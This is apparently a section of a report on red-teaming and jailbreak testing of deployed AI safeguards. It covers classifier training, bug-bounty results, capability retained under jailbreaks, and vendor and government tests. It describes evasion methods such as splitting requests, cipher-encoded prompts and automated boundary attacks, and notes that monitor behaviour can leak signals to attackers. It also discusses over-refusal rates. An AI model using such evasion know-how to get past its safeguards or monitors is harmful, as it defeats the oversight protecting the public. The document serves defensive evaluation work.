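Testers should also record each attempt, which layer blocked it, if any, and the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to recalculate the attack success rates. Testers could publish most of this record but leave out the prompts and answers, so other researchers could recalculate the rate for a different number of attempts without getting a working attack.

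## What tests of deployed systems have found

AI companies publish only some details of the safety layers and thresholds in their products. This makes tests of those products harder to interpret than laboratory experiments, but the tests involve the systems that real attackers face. Anthropic has documented one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail.

### Training a classifier from a written policy

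Anthropic introduced the method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its constitution is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. The rules about allowed content are meant to limit over-refusal.

A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fall under each rule. The developers then vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. An automated red-teaming program adds more attacks. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on all of these examples and a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new training data, which is much faster than collecting and labelling examples by hand.

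The output classifier has to judge an answer while the target model is still writing it. Anthropic trains it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y,\,p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from $y$.

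A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If both are equally common in the training data, this loss is lowest when the classifier gives the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, although nothing in the opening is harmful. For the activation probes in the later system, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the penalty at token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

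where $z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score before conversion to a probability. At $\tau = 1$, the setting they used, a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then rate an innocent opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs it a great deal.

### The first human red-teaming exercise

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, and an estimated 183 actively participated. They had a description of the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242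 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When the graders required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Some of the partial successes were weaker than their scores suggest. In the most successful reports, participants had mostly either reworded the questions until they seemed innocent or obtained answers so long that they matched the grading rubric. Human testers can evidently exploit a judge, as automated searches can.

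One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the jailbreak's success to a software error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A test of the classifier by itself would have missed the error.

Anthropic also used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without refusal training and 14% on a model with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions, which made the answers less useful to an attacker.

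The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold access to it. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with an expanded list of allowed content and new thresholds. These raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never tested this version, so the evidence that it resists jailbreaks comes from automated tests.

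Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers, but the 2025 paper reports none. The two may refer to different bounties.

### Four versions of the safeguard

Further testing found two weaknesses in the design with separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could split up a forbidden request so that the input classifier did not recognize it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues developed the exchange classifier in response, then looked for ways to run it with less computation.

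Participants in later bounties had to get answers to eight questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Added computation, relative to the first system | Production traffic refused |
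|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

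The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row lists only one vulnerability. If the final system had been no better than the cascade, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that exchange classifiers are better than separate ones is stronger. The three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first system. These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they were not, and the target models, questions and payments also differed between tests.

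Cunningham and colleagues also tested why a probe and a classifier work well together, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. Yang found a similar advantage in combining text patterns with a chat model, so two results now support combining layers that work in different ways. The recorded attacks did not target the probe, though new attacks might.

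The time needed to find a jailbreak varied widely. Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and did not get it to answer all eight questions.

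The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the cascade either, but experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and substantial effort, did. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped team could find.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One attack lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. If all strong jailbreaks had this effect, defenders would have some protection even after every layer had failed.

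Researchers at Anthropic tested this idea in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, government institutes and published research, and applied them to five Claude models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks, mostly on biology, as a substitute for requests that would really help someone make a weapon. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a careful attacker would. If $a_0$ is a model's normal accuracy and $a_J$ its accuracy under a jailbreak, the loss of ability is

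$$\frac{a_0-a_J}{a_0}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Many of the jailbreaks wrote the request in a cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Upgrading the target model can therefore make an old jailbreak more dangerous.

The loss was greater on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly test recall. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that needed the least reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task that required several actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Performance on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well a jailbroken model could help with a long project.

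The researchers also measured how often each jailbreak evaded the classifier that Anthropic had deployed against biological misuse. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues, evaded it in 92% to 100% of cases on the three protected models, which lost less than 5% of their ability. The closest competing jailbreak evaded it in 84% of cases on two of the models and reduced their ability by 10% to 14%. Some complex ciphers also often evaded the classifier, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third.

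The evasion test used 25 harmful prompts, so a 92% evasion rate means the classifier blocked two of them. It counted every exchange the classifier did not block as an evasion, even if the target model refused, so the figures are not attack success rates. They also do not measure the effect of account monitoring, which might have stopped the long search needed to develop the attack.

Even with these limits, the study shows that defenders cannot count on a jailbreak to make the model's answers worse. Among variants of the Boundary Point attack, those that fooled the classifier best degraded the answers no more than the others did, so a stricter classifier would not necessarily force attackers to accept worse answers. The researchers recommend that developers leave this supposed protection out of their safety cases, the documents in which they argue that a model is safe enough to release.

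### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards and the tests run on them.

Astra has refusal training, and fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A separate reasoning model checks these conversations against OpenAI's policy and can block the answer. In some higher-risk uses, activation probes also monitor Astra as it writes. If the probes detect a likely problem, the system pauses the text until another check confirms the problem or rules it out. This limits how much of a harmful answer a user can read, but an attacker may infer from the pause that a probe has reacted.

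OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make the two layers less likely to fail together. The aim makes sense, but the experiments on N-version programming show that separate development does not guarantee independent failures.

OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot obtain. They retested old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations and ran automated searches for new ones. For one part of this work, generating Astra's replies alone took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits in OpenAI's benchmark tests. The searches for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations, which it continues to test.

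Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks. A special interface showed them which stage of the pipeline had blocked a request, which corresponds to the semi-separable access that McKenzie and colleagues describe. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task, so lesser failures may not have counted. OpenAI does not report how many hours these teams worked, and its account of jailbreak testing includes no government institute.

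SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how well Astra with its safeguards separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Part of the improvement may come from refusing more requests overall rather than from distinguishing them more accurately.

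The largest improvements reported in the system card are in the target model tested without its outer layers. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. This gap greatly exaggerates the progress, because attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's own score is more informative. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the model did not simply learn to recognize one attacker's style. But the attackers had not adapted these prompts to Astra.

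Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, tested Astra on prompt injection with its safeguards switched on. It used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from its competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards but does not sell the products, so it has less reason than a developer to prefer a good result. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but that safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. That comparison covers only two models, and the institute adds that safeguards vary a lot between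 models.

The institute often depends on companies for access. According to BrainAI Pro's summary of an OpenAI announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the institute could use non-public tools and design details. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the software, policies or classifiers. OpenAI also measured improvements in its monitoring using universal jailbreaks that the institute had found.

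The institute later found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. The earlier repairs evidently did not remove every such weakness from OpenAI's next systems, but they did not necessarily fail, since the new jailbreak may have exploited a different flaw or a new capability.

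### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported flaw in a safeguard led to the withdrawal of a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with its largest safety margin so far, so the model's classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Selected partners could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

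The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

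Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), it called the flaw narrow and not universal. In later tests, it found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tested could also write the demonstration. These results are good evidence that the reported cases gave attackers little new help. They are weaker evidence that the bypass itself is minor, because someone might have used the same technique on a problem that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the model's unique abilities.

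Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Outside researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This helps honest users, who get an answer and know why it came from a different model. But attackers also learn from the notice that the classifier blocked their request, which is the kind of information McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to conceal.

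### Retraining, bounties and restricted access

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. After the suspension, Anthropic began to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A universal jailbreak that works at the first attempt would score much higher than a narrow trick that reproduces what weaker models already do.

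Anthropic also opened a new bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and planned a team to monitor reports around the clock. For the most severe cases, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. Fast repairs matter most when a jailbreak is already public, because attackers can use it until it is fixed.

Developers can add new kinds of layers as well as retrain existing ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cybersecurity misuse. OpenAI also extended the safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found. For Astra, it worked more on the target model's own resistance and on detecting harm spread over several conversations.

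Another response is to restrict a capability to approved users. OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which security staff use to check whether a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. Restricted access therefore lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public while still letting some legitimate specialists use the capability. It also makes those specialists' accounts more valuable to steal, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. Approved users must turn on stronger account security before they can use the defender settings.

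If an account repeatedly triggers the monitors, OpenAI may also switch it to a stricter version of the model, remove its access to some capabilities or ban it. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is a coarse tool and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

### Whether repairs survive a new search

Retesting an old jailbreak is the easiest way to check a fix. OpenAI found no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks it tried on Astra, and Anthropic's new classifier blocked nearly all attempts that used the reported Fable 5 technique. These tests show that the developers fixed the known problems, but an attacker would change the technique once it stopped working.

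Even an unchanged technique may sometimes get through, especially if an attacker tries it many times. But Anthropic says the resulting answers may lack the detail an attacker would need, and repeated attempts could draw attention to the attacker's account.

Testers who start a new search tend to find new jailbreaks, even after developers have improved their systems. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks of Astra after the old ones had stopped working. Experts found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's cascade after exchange classifiers had made the earlier attacks harder. In both cases, the new attacks may well have taken more effort than the old ones.

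Anthropic began working on mitigations for Boundary Point Jailbreaking after the November 2025 tests. In the study published in May 2026, the attack still evaded the latest deployed classifier in at least 92% of cases.

A more informative test of a repair would run the original search again from the beginning and record how much more effort it needs. The baseline for Boundary Point Jailbreaking is the 660,000 queries its search took against Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. If a new search needed ten times as many, the repair would be useful even if the attack eventually succeeded, because the operator would have far more chances to detect it.
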